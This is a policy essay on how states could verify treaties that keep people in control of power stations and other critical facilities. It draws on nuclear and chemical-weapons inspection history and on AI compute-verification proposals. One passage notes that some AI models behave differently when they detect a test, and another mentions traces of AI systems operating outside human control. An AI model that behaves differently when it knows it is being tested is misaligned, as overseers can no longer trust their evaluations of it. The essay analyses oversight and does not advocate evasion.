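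Secret software changes are also harder to detect than secret plutonium production. A state that wants to make plutonium secretly in a declared reactor has to put uranium in and take it out again, and inspectors may notice either step. In minutes, a plant can load a program that bypasses its operator, and it can remove the program before the next visit. Inspectors could repeat the design check after every modification. If a plant updated its control software weekly, and every check took two inspectors 35 hours each, as the NRC's cybersecurity inspections do, the checks would take 3,640 hours a year, the work of about two full-time inspectors.

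Even then, inspectors would be checking only the changes that the state declared. The IAEA treats an unreported change to a plant's design as a possible sign of diversion, and a staffing treaty could treat unreported changes the same way, but someone would still have to notice them. Inspectors could avoid much of this work if an independent physical switch made the equipment wait for a person, because a software update cannot change how the switch is wired.

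### Iran since June 2025

Safeguards depend on the state continuing to let inspectors in. Iran reduced their access in February 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and giving early notice of new plants. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency's board found on June 12, 2025, that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day and agreed to an immediate visit. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, and the United States joined in on June 22. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

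The agency estimated that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one within a month. By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to check the stock for 17 months.

Inspectors regained only some of their access. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo, and inspectors visited several undamaged sites that autumn. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on November 20, the day the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections once more. Its inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation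 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). On November 19, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Bushehr was the only place they had inspected in the most recent quarter.

Elsewhere the IAEA has had to rely largely on satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

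The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say there is no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed under military threat, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible was blaming the victim, according to a state media report, Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran's complaint has some merit, because the bombing stopped inspections that it had agreed to, but it later also refused access to sites that the bombing had not damaged. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists that Iran cannot suspend its obligations.

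A state that had agreed to keep people at its critical posts could withdraw access in the same way. Its refusal would be a warning but would not prove that it had automated anything, just as the IAEA cannot say that Iran has diverted its uranium. The state might also have an honest reason to refuse, because a list of the posts and controls at its power stations would be useful to an enemy planning sabotage. It could also keep admitting inspectors to a few fully staffed plants while it barred them from the rest, so the number of inspections would be a poor measure of compliance.

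The effects of a gap in monitoring would differ, however. If inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with 440.9 kg. Inspectors who returned to a power station after 17 months would have only the state's own records of who had worked there in the meantime. But unstaffed shifts do not create a stockpile, so the inspectors could start afresh once people were back at their posts and in control. The state would still keep the experience it had gained from running its plants without people for 17 months.

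### The nuclear analogy in AI governance

Writers on AI policy often draw on nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. The main proposals for inspection concern AI models and the chips that run them, not human staff, but some of the arguments apply to both.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for modelling AI oversight on nuclear safeguards. The most advanced AI needs huge, expensive data centres and chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors would have physical things to count and few companies to watch. Many steps in the chain have only one to three suppliers, while the nuclear goods under export control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor national AI rules, with only compliant countries allowed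 to import the best chips. He accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train advanced models with less computing power or on scattered machines.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points out some of the gaps in such a system. People can already download smaller models and run them on ordinary computers, and in 2025 American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Gomes still wants an international body with a role similar to the IAEA's, but one that makes open models safer through checks built into the hardware instead of mainly restricting access to them.

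Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objects that the IAEA's strength comes from physical measurement. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the state they inspect. Testing can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that the model lacks one, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

Rost's objection is strong against treaties that would limit what AI systems can do. It is weaker against a rule that a person must physically close a switch, because an inspector can check the switch without understanding the AI. But if the rule only requires a person to approve the AI's decisions, the inspector has to judge whether that person could have recognised a bad one, and the objection applies again. Belfield's argument applies less well to staffing, because only a few companies can make the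 most advanced chips, while every country has power stations, ports or factories with posts to inspect.

Rost also observes that detecting a violation does not guarantee that it will be corrected. Any country may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 90 days' notice, as North Korea showed in 2003, and a permanent member of the UN Security Council can block punishment of an ally. Iran's disputes with the IAEA had lasted more than two decades before the bombing of its nuclear sites.

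Hatz replies to critics of the analogy that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It can supply concepts, help people rule out methods that will not work, and encourage them to consider ambitious ideas. The labour account is a poor match for a uranium account, but it is useful in this way because it shows how large a cut in staff inspectors could detect from the records and how much they would still have to check by watching the posts.

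The success of an automation limit may also depend on timing, as it did with nuclear controls. Hatz cites a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which found that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and wanted to stop others from acquiring them. A country with the best robots might be equally unwilling to accept an automation limit, and its rivals might distrust any limit it proposed after automating its own plants.

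## Finding automated facilities that were never declared

Foreign inspectors could watch every post at every power station a state had declared and still know nothing about a station it hadn't declared. The IAEA learned this in Iraq. Before 1991 its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre, where Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium and testing uranium enrichment equipment in other buildings on the site, which the inspectors had never visited.

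Much of what Iraq had declared was true. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that Iraq declared the uranium concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal and did not misuse it. But Iraq also produced more than 100 tons of its own, which the rules did not require it to report at that stage of processing. Inspectors distinguish between correctness, meaning what was declared is true, and completeness, meaning nothing was left out. A perfect check of the imported uranium would have shown that Iraq's declaration of it was correct, without showing whether Iraq's declarations were complete.

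The rules made it hard to look further. Inspectors could normally go only to agreed points inside declared facilities. Iraq did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material, so it could lawfully have kept a nearly finished plant secret. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but its officials had come to see this as a confrontational step that needed compelling evidence. At least one government already suspected the site at Tarmiya before the 1991 Gulf War, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up a tip about it.

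Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the war and the UN Security Council gave them far greater powers. One of them, in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, called these "dream conditions for verification". Even then they relied on imperfect information from governments about where to look. The first team heard that Tarmiya might be enriching uranium with centrifuges, but the plant used electromagnets.

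### Access at short notice

The Additional Protocol of 1997 closed many of these gaps. States that accept it must describe their whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site. The IAEA can also ask to visit other places if it has a question or finds an inconsistency. According to the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2020), the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site. States must also promptly issue inspectors one-year, multiple-entry visas so that visa delays don't prevent visits at such short notice.

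Short-notice visits have worked. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA visited three undeclared places in Iran under the protocol and found man-made uranium particles at each.

Completeness still takes much longer to establish than correctness. By June 2026, 140 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*. The EU noted that month that the IAEA had reached its "broader conclusion", which covers undeclared as well as declared material, for only 75 states. It was still evaluating another 63.

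How well inspections at 24 hours' notice would work for a staffing treaty depends on how the owner automated the plant. The Norwegian company Equinor opened the Oseberg H oil platform in 2018, and it normally has nobody aboard. It has no living quarters or toilet, and Equinor expected to send maintenance crews only once or twice a year. Nobody could make that platform look staffed by the next day. If the owner of a conventional power station automated it and sent the operators home, the station would still have a control room, lockers and a canteen, and the owner could bring in a crew from another plant overnight.

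### What a satellite can see

Inspectors would need a way to choose which undeclared places to visit. An automated factory may have an empty car park and dark windows, but it may also look much like any other factory.

Nobody appears to have published error rates for spotting unstaffed factories from a distance. The ratings below are therefore rough judgements.

| Sign | What it can reveal | Innocent explanation | Cost of imitation |
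| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parked cars | Roughly how many people drove to work | Staff come by bus | Low: park old cars there |
| Shift traffic | People arriving and leaving at set times | Flexible hours | Moderate: somebody has to drive |
| Lighting | Whether anyone needs to see | Blinds, or a building without windows | Very low: a timer |
| Heat | Whether machines or heating are on | Good insulation | Low: heaters |
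| Power use | Roughly how much the plant is producing | New, more efficient machines | Usually unnecessary, because automation changes it little |
| Deliveries | Output, and supplies such as food for a canteen | Staff bring lunch | Low for food, high for false output |
| Job advertisements | Whether the company wants workers | Few people leave | Very low: advertise jobs that do not exist |

A mismatch between signs can be informative even though a single sign rarely is. If a factory seems busy from its lorry traffic and power use but almost nobody arrives for work, an inspector has a reason to visit. A cheater can respond by faking the workers, which costs much less than faking the output.

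Known automated factories show how much these signs vary. Since about 2001, the Japanese company FANUC has run a factory where robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. An executive said the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights. An infrared satellite camera might detect that, but a company trying to hide its automation would leave them on.

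The Philips shaver factory at Drachten, in the Netherlands, would be harder to identify. In 2012 it had 128 robot arms and several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many workers as a sister factory in China. Several dozen workers still fill part of a car park, so an analyst would have needed the Chinese factory, or something like it, for comparison. FANUC, Philips and Equinor all publicised their automation, so these cases also provide little evidence of how often remote observers would find a factory whose owner was hiding it.

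Power use is a better signal for finding data centres than for finding unstaffed factories. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that energy monitoring can detect large clusters of AI chips and that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate. Unstaffed factories are harder to identify, because machines use most of a factory's power whether or not people are there. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, so 200 give off about 20 kilowatts, which is 0.4% of the power used by a five-megawatt factory.

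The critical posts at a power station are even harder to count from above, because there are so few of them. In the invented labour account, the company automated two of six posts, which leaves two fewer cars in the car park at any moment. Even a perfect photograph would not show that the posts had been automated, since two people might be sharing lifts or on holiday.

Working patterns are also easy to fake. Bollinger and colleagues rate 12 possible traces of AI systems operating outside human control. They give a low rating to continuous activity at an inhuman pace because it is "easily mimicked". A factory could likewise stop its machines at lunchtime to appear staffed. Bollinger and colleagues rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings somewhat higher. For a factory, these might show that a company had bought robots and stopped buying work clothes. But a foreign inspector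 would have to get them from a state that may be helping to hide the plant.

### Most of the suspects are innocent

Suppose a country has 10,000 plants that should be staffed, of which 100 are secretly automated. A method that combines several remote signs catches 90% of the automated plants and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secretly automated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
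| Properly staffed | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged plants, about 15%, are in violation. As in the earlier example of understaffed shifts, most of the flags are wrong because violations are rare. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% without the method missing any more violations.

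A second, independent method with the same accuracy would flag 81 of the automated plants among the 585 suspected ones and about 25 of the others, so roughly three in four of the plants flagged by both methods would be automated. But counts of parked cars and of shift traffic are not independent, because a staffed plant whose workers arrive by company bus looks empty by both measures.

Deliberate imitation weakens the method more. If cheap decoys reduced the detection rate from 90% to 20%, the method would still flag 495 honest plants but only 20 automated ones. Fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct, and 80 automated plants would go undetected.

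Whether 495 false alarms are tolerable depends on how inspectors and governments respond to a flag. If two inspectors each spent 35 hours at every flagged plant, the visits would take 40,950 working hours, a manageable load equal to about a year's work for 23 people, excluding travel. If each flag led to a formal accusation by a foreign government, the arrangement would probably collapse within months.

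The ten plants that were never flagged are the main problem for completeness. Inspectors could visit unflagged plants at random, but they would need about 1,940 visits for a 90% chance of finding even one of the ten. In practice, nobody would know in advance how many plants were hidden, so if a search found nothing, inspectors could not tell whether there were few violations or the method was poor.

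### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure for inspecting suspected sites that a state has not declared. Under Article IX, as published in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council of the OPCW, the treaty's organisation, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

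The detailed rules are in FAS's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The accuser names the site, explains its suspicion and supplies the information behind it. It also draws a perimeter, which must run at least ten metres outside any building. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, and may propose a different perimeter as long as it encloses the whole of the one requested. For an undeclared site, the deadlines after landing are:

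| Hours after landing | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The state has brought the inspectors to the site |
| 108 | The state lets them in, even if they spent up to 72 hours arguing about the perimeter |

The inspection may last up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more. The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base and a final one within 30 days of the inspection.

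Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit what the inspectors' chemical tests can identify. It may also limit how many buildings they enter, but let them choose which ones. If they choose five of 20 buildings at random, and three of the 20 contain evidence, they have a 60% chance of entering at least one that does. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is not part of a violation.

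These rules would need changes to work for staffing. With 12 hours' notice and 108 hours' delay, a state could have five days to find a crew. Exit monitoring would not reveal the crew's arrival, because the convention's inspectors look for vehicles carrying away chemicals. They are not allowed to inspect people or vehicles entering the site, or people and private cars leaving it. A staffing inspector would want to count everyone who arrived after the state was notified.

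Managed access could also hide the evidence, since a covered screen or logged-off computer may be what runs the plant. A physical test would partly solve this problem. The state could cover every screen, have the operator remove the key and let the inspectors watch whether the breaker closed. They would learn something about who controlled the breaker without seeing how the software worked.

### Why no state has used them

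No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW still has to be ready for one, and it reported its progress to its council in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have had reason to request one. The United States believes that Russia has an undeclared chemical weapons programme, but FDD (2026), a Washington research group, wrote in February 2026 that OPCW members had responded only with statements, a formal request for clarification and Russia's exclusion from co-chairing the council. FDD recommended a technical assistance visit, a milder procedure that the countries accusing Russia could request for themselves.

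Syria was perhaps a better opportunity for a challenge inspection. It joined the convention in 2013, and its declared weapons programme was thought to be gone by 2016. According to SIPRI, investigators later established that Syria had not complied and had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed suspected chemical sites there. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

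Governments probably hold back for several reasons. An accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can detect. If the accused government cleans the site in time, the inspectors' report will make it look innocent. The council can also investigate whether the accuser abused its rights and consider charging it for the inspection. The accused government may also demand an inspection in return.

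Quieter methods are sometimes enough. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, judges that the OPCW has successfully handled a range of lapses through responses such as informal clarification and technical help. These methods suit a state that has made a mistake or lacks expertise, but they are much less promising when a state is lying.

The IAEA's special inspections have a similar history. By 1993 the agency had carried out only one, at the request of a new Romanian government that wanted to clear up its predecessor's activities. That year it demanded access to two suspected waste stores in North Korea, after samples and American satellite images cast doubt on the country's declaration. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. The Additional Protocol's visits have been easier to use, partly because the IAEA can request one to settle an inconsistency without accusing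 the country of a violation. A yearly quota of random visits to check staffing would have the same advantage, and would also hide which visits came from a tip.

### Inspections under the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would make inspections harder to start but much longer.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
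| Council decision | Goes ahead unless three-quarters object | Needs 30 of 51 votes |
| Time to arrive | As soon as possible, after at least 12 hours' notice | Within six days of the request |
| Area | One site | Up to 1,000 square kilometres |
| Maximum length | 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more | 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 |

The slower timetable makes sense for a nuclear explosion because seismic stations around the world may detect the blast and narrow down where it happened, and because the evidence lasts. Small aftershocks can continue for weeks, and radioactive argon, which can seep up through the ground, takes 35 days to lose half its activity.

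Seismometers can't detect an empty control room, and its owner could restaff it in the six days the nuclear test ban treaty allows for inspectors to arrive. A staffing treaty would therefore need much faster access than either that treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention offers, along with the convention's presumption that an inspection goes ahead. Long inspections, like the 60 days the test ban treaty allows, would still be useful because a borrowed crew would find it harder to pose convincingly for 60 days than for an afternoon, especially if its own plant needed it back.

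### Plants that switch over later

Even fast access would fail against a state that keeps every post filled while preparing to run its facilities without people. Its car parks would be full, it would pay real wages, and a surprise visit would find a qualified crew at work. There would be no unstaffed plant to find until the state switched on automation it had installed earlier.

Inspectors could look for signs that a state is preparing to build an undeclared facility. Iraq's secret nuclear programme needed specialised workshops and imported equipment long before it needed uranium, and the Additional Protocol now requires states to report some of that manufacturing and their exports of certain nuclear equipment. A staffing treaty could similarly ask suppliers to report sales of valve motors and remote-control systems. But the protocol's lists cover only nuclear items, not dual-use goods, and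 the IAEA does not systematically verify exports even of the listed items. Because valve motors have many legitimate uses, governments would have to accept far more reporting than they did for nuclear weapons, and most of the reports would be about innocent sales.

Random visits might catch a switch to automation soon after it happened, provided the crew had left. If inspectors visit each plant at random about once a month, they have a 15% chance of visiting a particular plant within five days of the switch. If a state switches 20 plants at once, the chance of visiting at least one of them in that time rises to 96%. A large switch is therefore hard to hide for long, but the state no longer needs the workers by the time inspectors discover it.

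A state could also install automated controls while keeping the human operators at their posts, and then neither a satellite nor a headcount would reveal the change. Inspectors would have to find the second control link to the equipment before anyone used it, so the treaty would need to ban installing that link as well as using it.

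## Whether states could verify limits on each other's automation

Suppose the United States and China agreed that their largest power stations may run only with a person's consent. Each would want evidence that the other was obeying. The claim that they could get it, and could make cheating unprofitable, has five premises:

1. The two states can define the actions and posts reserved for people, and declare them all.
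2. Inspectors can get evidence that the inspected state does not control.
3. A state can show that its people are in control without giving away secrets.
4. Inspectors can find hidden automation in time for the other state to respond.
5. A state that cheats can expect to lose more than it gains.

All five have to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance, the claim as a whole would have only a 33% chance.

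### What governments have promised so far

National regulators already define posts precisely, as the NRC does for reactor crews, but governments have been much vaguer with one another.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first such agreement between the two countries, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The other nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, along with India and Pakistan, have made similar commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

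These promises differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement covers only the decision. If a president decided whether to use nuclear weapons based on an AI system's missile warning that nobody had checked, that would satisfy the Lima statement, because he made the decision himself, but it would probably break the 2022 promise. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the principle of keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient".

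The UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on military AI in December 2024, and governments submitted comments. Russia called human control an important constraint, but opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define it. American officials don't use the phrase either, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). American and Chinese experts have met unofficially since 2019 and have written parallel lists of definitions, described in Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. By October 2025, they had not agreed on a single list.

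Talks between the United States and China moved slowly in 2026. China announced an AI dialogue after a summit in May, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reported that both sides agreed in September to hold the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

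Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had reached an agreement on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is far weaker, because it would allow drones to choose every target once a person had launched the operation.

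*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

None of these promises gives an inspector anything to check. They name no post or machine, and they include no declarations, right of access, deadline or penalty. An article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi tell their governments to work out how to verify the nuclear promise, but as of July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing it. The incident channel could still help by letting one government ask the other about a suspicious event before making an accusation.

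A treaty on power stations could avoid much of the argument over what counts as "meaningful" human control by specifying a circuit. It might require, for example, that current reach a certain breaker only while a person holds a switch closed. But diplomats would have to list every action that matters and revise the list as the stations changed, and each state would want to leave out the actions it most hoped to automate.

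### Where independent evidence could come from

Researchers have worked out in some detail how states might check each other's AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how to locate AI chips, confirm that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run, and make sure that a safety test examines the right model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "layers" of verification, three based on hardware and three on people.

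| What states would have to provide | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Whistleblowers and staff who answer inspectors' questions | The same, plus spies and analysts from national intelligence agencies |
| Sites | Data centres where inspectors can count chips and install cameras | Data centres with monitoring equipment, and small computing centres that both sides trust |
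| Hardware | Chips that report their location, or a secure processor beside each chip | Security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters |

Servers around the world could verify roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their messages. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km from the server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key. If somebody extracts the key, another device can reply in the chip's place while the chip is moved elsewhere.

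Inspectors could check how a data centre uses its chips by keeping an account of computing time. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify what the chips were doing for 7 million of those hours, the remaining 200,000 would be too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. Inspectors would use this account to show that too little time was left for a violation, whereas they would use the labour account to show that people actually worked the hours the rule requires.

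Parts of both proposals would apply to critical facilities, though neither deals with staffing. Inspectors could interview power station workers as they would AI engineers, and a sensor on a breaker could record when the breaker moved. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology, which matters because most of their methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues think states would need little preparation to use the methods that rely on people, but expect cheaters to get round the hardware until researchers have made much more progress.

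Baker and colleagues describe their verification layers as largely independent, which is doubtful for whistleblowing and interviews, since both depend on the same employees. If whistleblowing, interviews and a sensor each miss a violation half the time and fail independently, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If the staff are so frightened that whistleblowing fails whenever interviews do, the figure rises to 25%. A state can frighten its own citizens far more effectively than a company can, so a staffing treaty should rely mainly on instruments and on what foreign inspectors see for themselves.

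The host will worry that the instruments contain spying equipment. Inspectors could bring ten identical sensors and let the host choose one to install and several to take apart. The inspectors could not hide a microphone in all ten without a serious risk of discovery.

### More assurance can expose more secrets

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. Each side would need data about the other's computing centres to check the declarations, but the same data could reveal how quickly the other side can mobilise its computers and where its bottlenecks are. The inspected state therefore restricts the data, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to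 demand more access. Greater access makes the inspected state more afraid of spying, so it restricts the data again.

AI could speed this up, because software that improves at finding violations also becomes better able to infer secrets from harmless-looking records. A state has to consider what its rival might learn by analyzing today's data with the software of 2030.

Power stations have the same problem. A log showing when every large generator in a country started and stopped would help an inspector check whether people gave the commands. It would also show an enemy which stations break down most often and how quickly the grid recovers, which could help the enemy plan an attack.

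Daley's argument is mainly conceptual, but history gives it some support. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were supposed to tell underground tests from earthquakes, but they might also have spied. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than scientific findings. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

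There is also evidence that rivals can sometimes escape the cycle. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams checked what left the plants but could not move freely inside them.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to give inspectors only the fact they need and let the inspected state check what they collected and kept. At a power station, a sealed box could compare the number of human commands with the number of times the breaker closed and report only whether they matched, without revealing the timing. Inspectors could also accept detailed records months late, as Altmann suggested for weapons.

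Daley also wants experts from both sides to work together to test methods of cheating, so that nobody can treat every imaginable trick as proof that a treaty is worthless. Scientists did similar preparatory work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle, not end it.

A physical switch would probably help more than any of them, because inspectors could test it without reading the software, which the host most wants to protect. Inspectors have no equally simple test for AI training, so Daley's argument seems stronger for AI training than for power stations.

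### Finding out in time

A large power station is easy to find because of its size and its power lines. States would have little trouble listing all the stations covered by a treaty limited to large ones, although inspectors would still have to look for hidden automation inside. Factories and small generators that supply a single site are harder to find.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips. This approach wouldn't work for a treaty on automation, because thousands of companies make motors and control computers for ordinary purposes.

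Even prompt discovery may not help much. If one state secretly automates its power stations, inspectors discover this after a month, and the other state needs a year to catch up, the cheater has a lead of 13 months. If inspectors had needed three months, the lead would have been 15. Faster inspection reduces only the smaller part of the delay, unless the honest state has also prepared to automate quickly, and those preparations would look much like a plan to break the treaty.

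A less ambitious treaty might let states automate a post as long as they gave a year's notice. Daley argues similarly that AI rivals who would never accept a cap on their progress might still accept a duty to warn each other. A notice requirement would reduce the danger of surprise, but it would not keep people in their posts.

### Making the penalty large enough

In the earlier example, automating two posts saved a power station $4.38 million a year in wages. A state that did this at 20 stations would save about $88 million a year. If inspectors had a 10% chance of catching it, the deterrence condition would require a penalty of about nine times the saving, or $790 million.

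The United States and China could threaten that much. They have arranged tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods, but had not finalised them by late November. A ten-point tariff on $30 billion of goods would come to $3 billion a year. Buyers in the country imposing the tariff would pay part of that, which might make the country hesitate to use it.

However, wages may be a small part of what a state stands to gain. Daley points out that a country far enough ahead in AI might expect a lasting advantage and so have no reason to accept monitoring. The same could be true of a country with the best robots. No plausible tariff would deter a government that expected automation to give it lasting military superiority. The penalty can therefore exceed the gain only while both sides expect the race to stay close.

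### A minimum regime for large power stations

A first agreement might cover 20 large power stations in each country. To ensure that each station keeps running only with its operators' consent, the agreement could require a timer that an operator has to renew with a key once in every eight-hour shift. If nobody renewed it, the station would gradually reduce its output and disconnect from the grid. Requiring a person only to start each generator would not be enough, because a station can then run for months without anyone. Automatic safety shutdowns would remain legal.

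The figures below are illustrative.

| Element | Minimum requirement | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | The 20 stations, their posts, and every circuit that can start a generator or reset the timer | The state may leave out a circuit |
| Access | Entry to the control room within six hours of naming a station, and a count of everyone who arrives after the notice | Six hours is enough to send the missing crew back |
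| Records | A sealed box that reports whether each shift had a key turn | The box doesn't show who turned the key |
| Inspectors | Foreign staff who live in the host country and visit each station about once a month at random | The host may watch them and warn the stations |
| Response times | An explanation within 24 hours of a mismatch, and a ruling by a joint commission within 30 days | The two sides may deadlock |
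| Penalties | More visits, then tariffs, then release of the other state from the same limit | Releasing the other state leaves fewer people in control |

If two inspectors each spent 24 hours on every visit, the visits would require 11,520 inspector-hours a year in each country, or the work of about seven people before travel and reserves. If one visit had a 50% chance of exposing a permanent bypass wire, three visits to the same station would have an 87.5% chance.

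Inspectors could test the timer without wasting electricity by asking the crew to withhold the key just before a planned maintenance shutdown. If the station kept running, the timer would have failed. If the station disconnected, the inspectors would know that the timer worked that day, and they could seal the cabinet.

Because of the timer, a strike, an epidemic or an armed attack could black out part of the country. Using only 20 stations and giving each a different deadline would reduce this risk, but grid operators would have good reason to object.

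### Rights that states have refused

The regime would need about 240 visits a year in each country. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a number between three and seven. The comparison is a little unfair because a power station is usually less secret than a nuclear test site, but it gives a sense of how much the treaty would require of states.

States have also refused short-notice access. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia completed a nuclear cooperation agreement that does not require the Saudis to accept the Additional Protocol. Thomas Countryman, a former State Department official who now chairs the Arms Control Association's board, says he insisted on the protocol in three rounds of discussions about ten years earlier, and that his insistence kept the two countries from starting negotiations. North Korea rejected a special inspection in 1993.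 No state is known to have asked for a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

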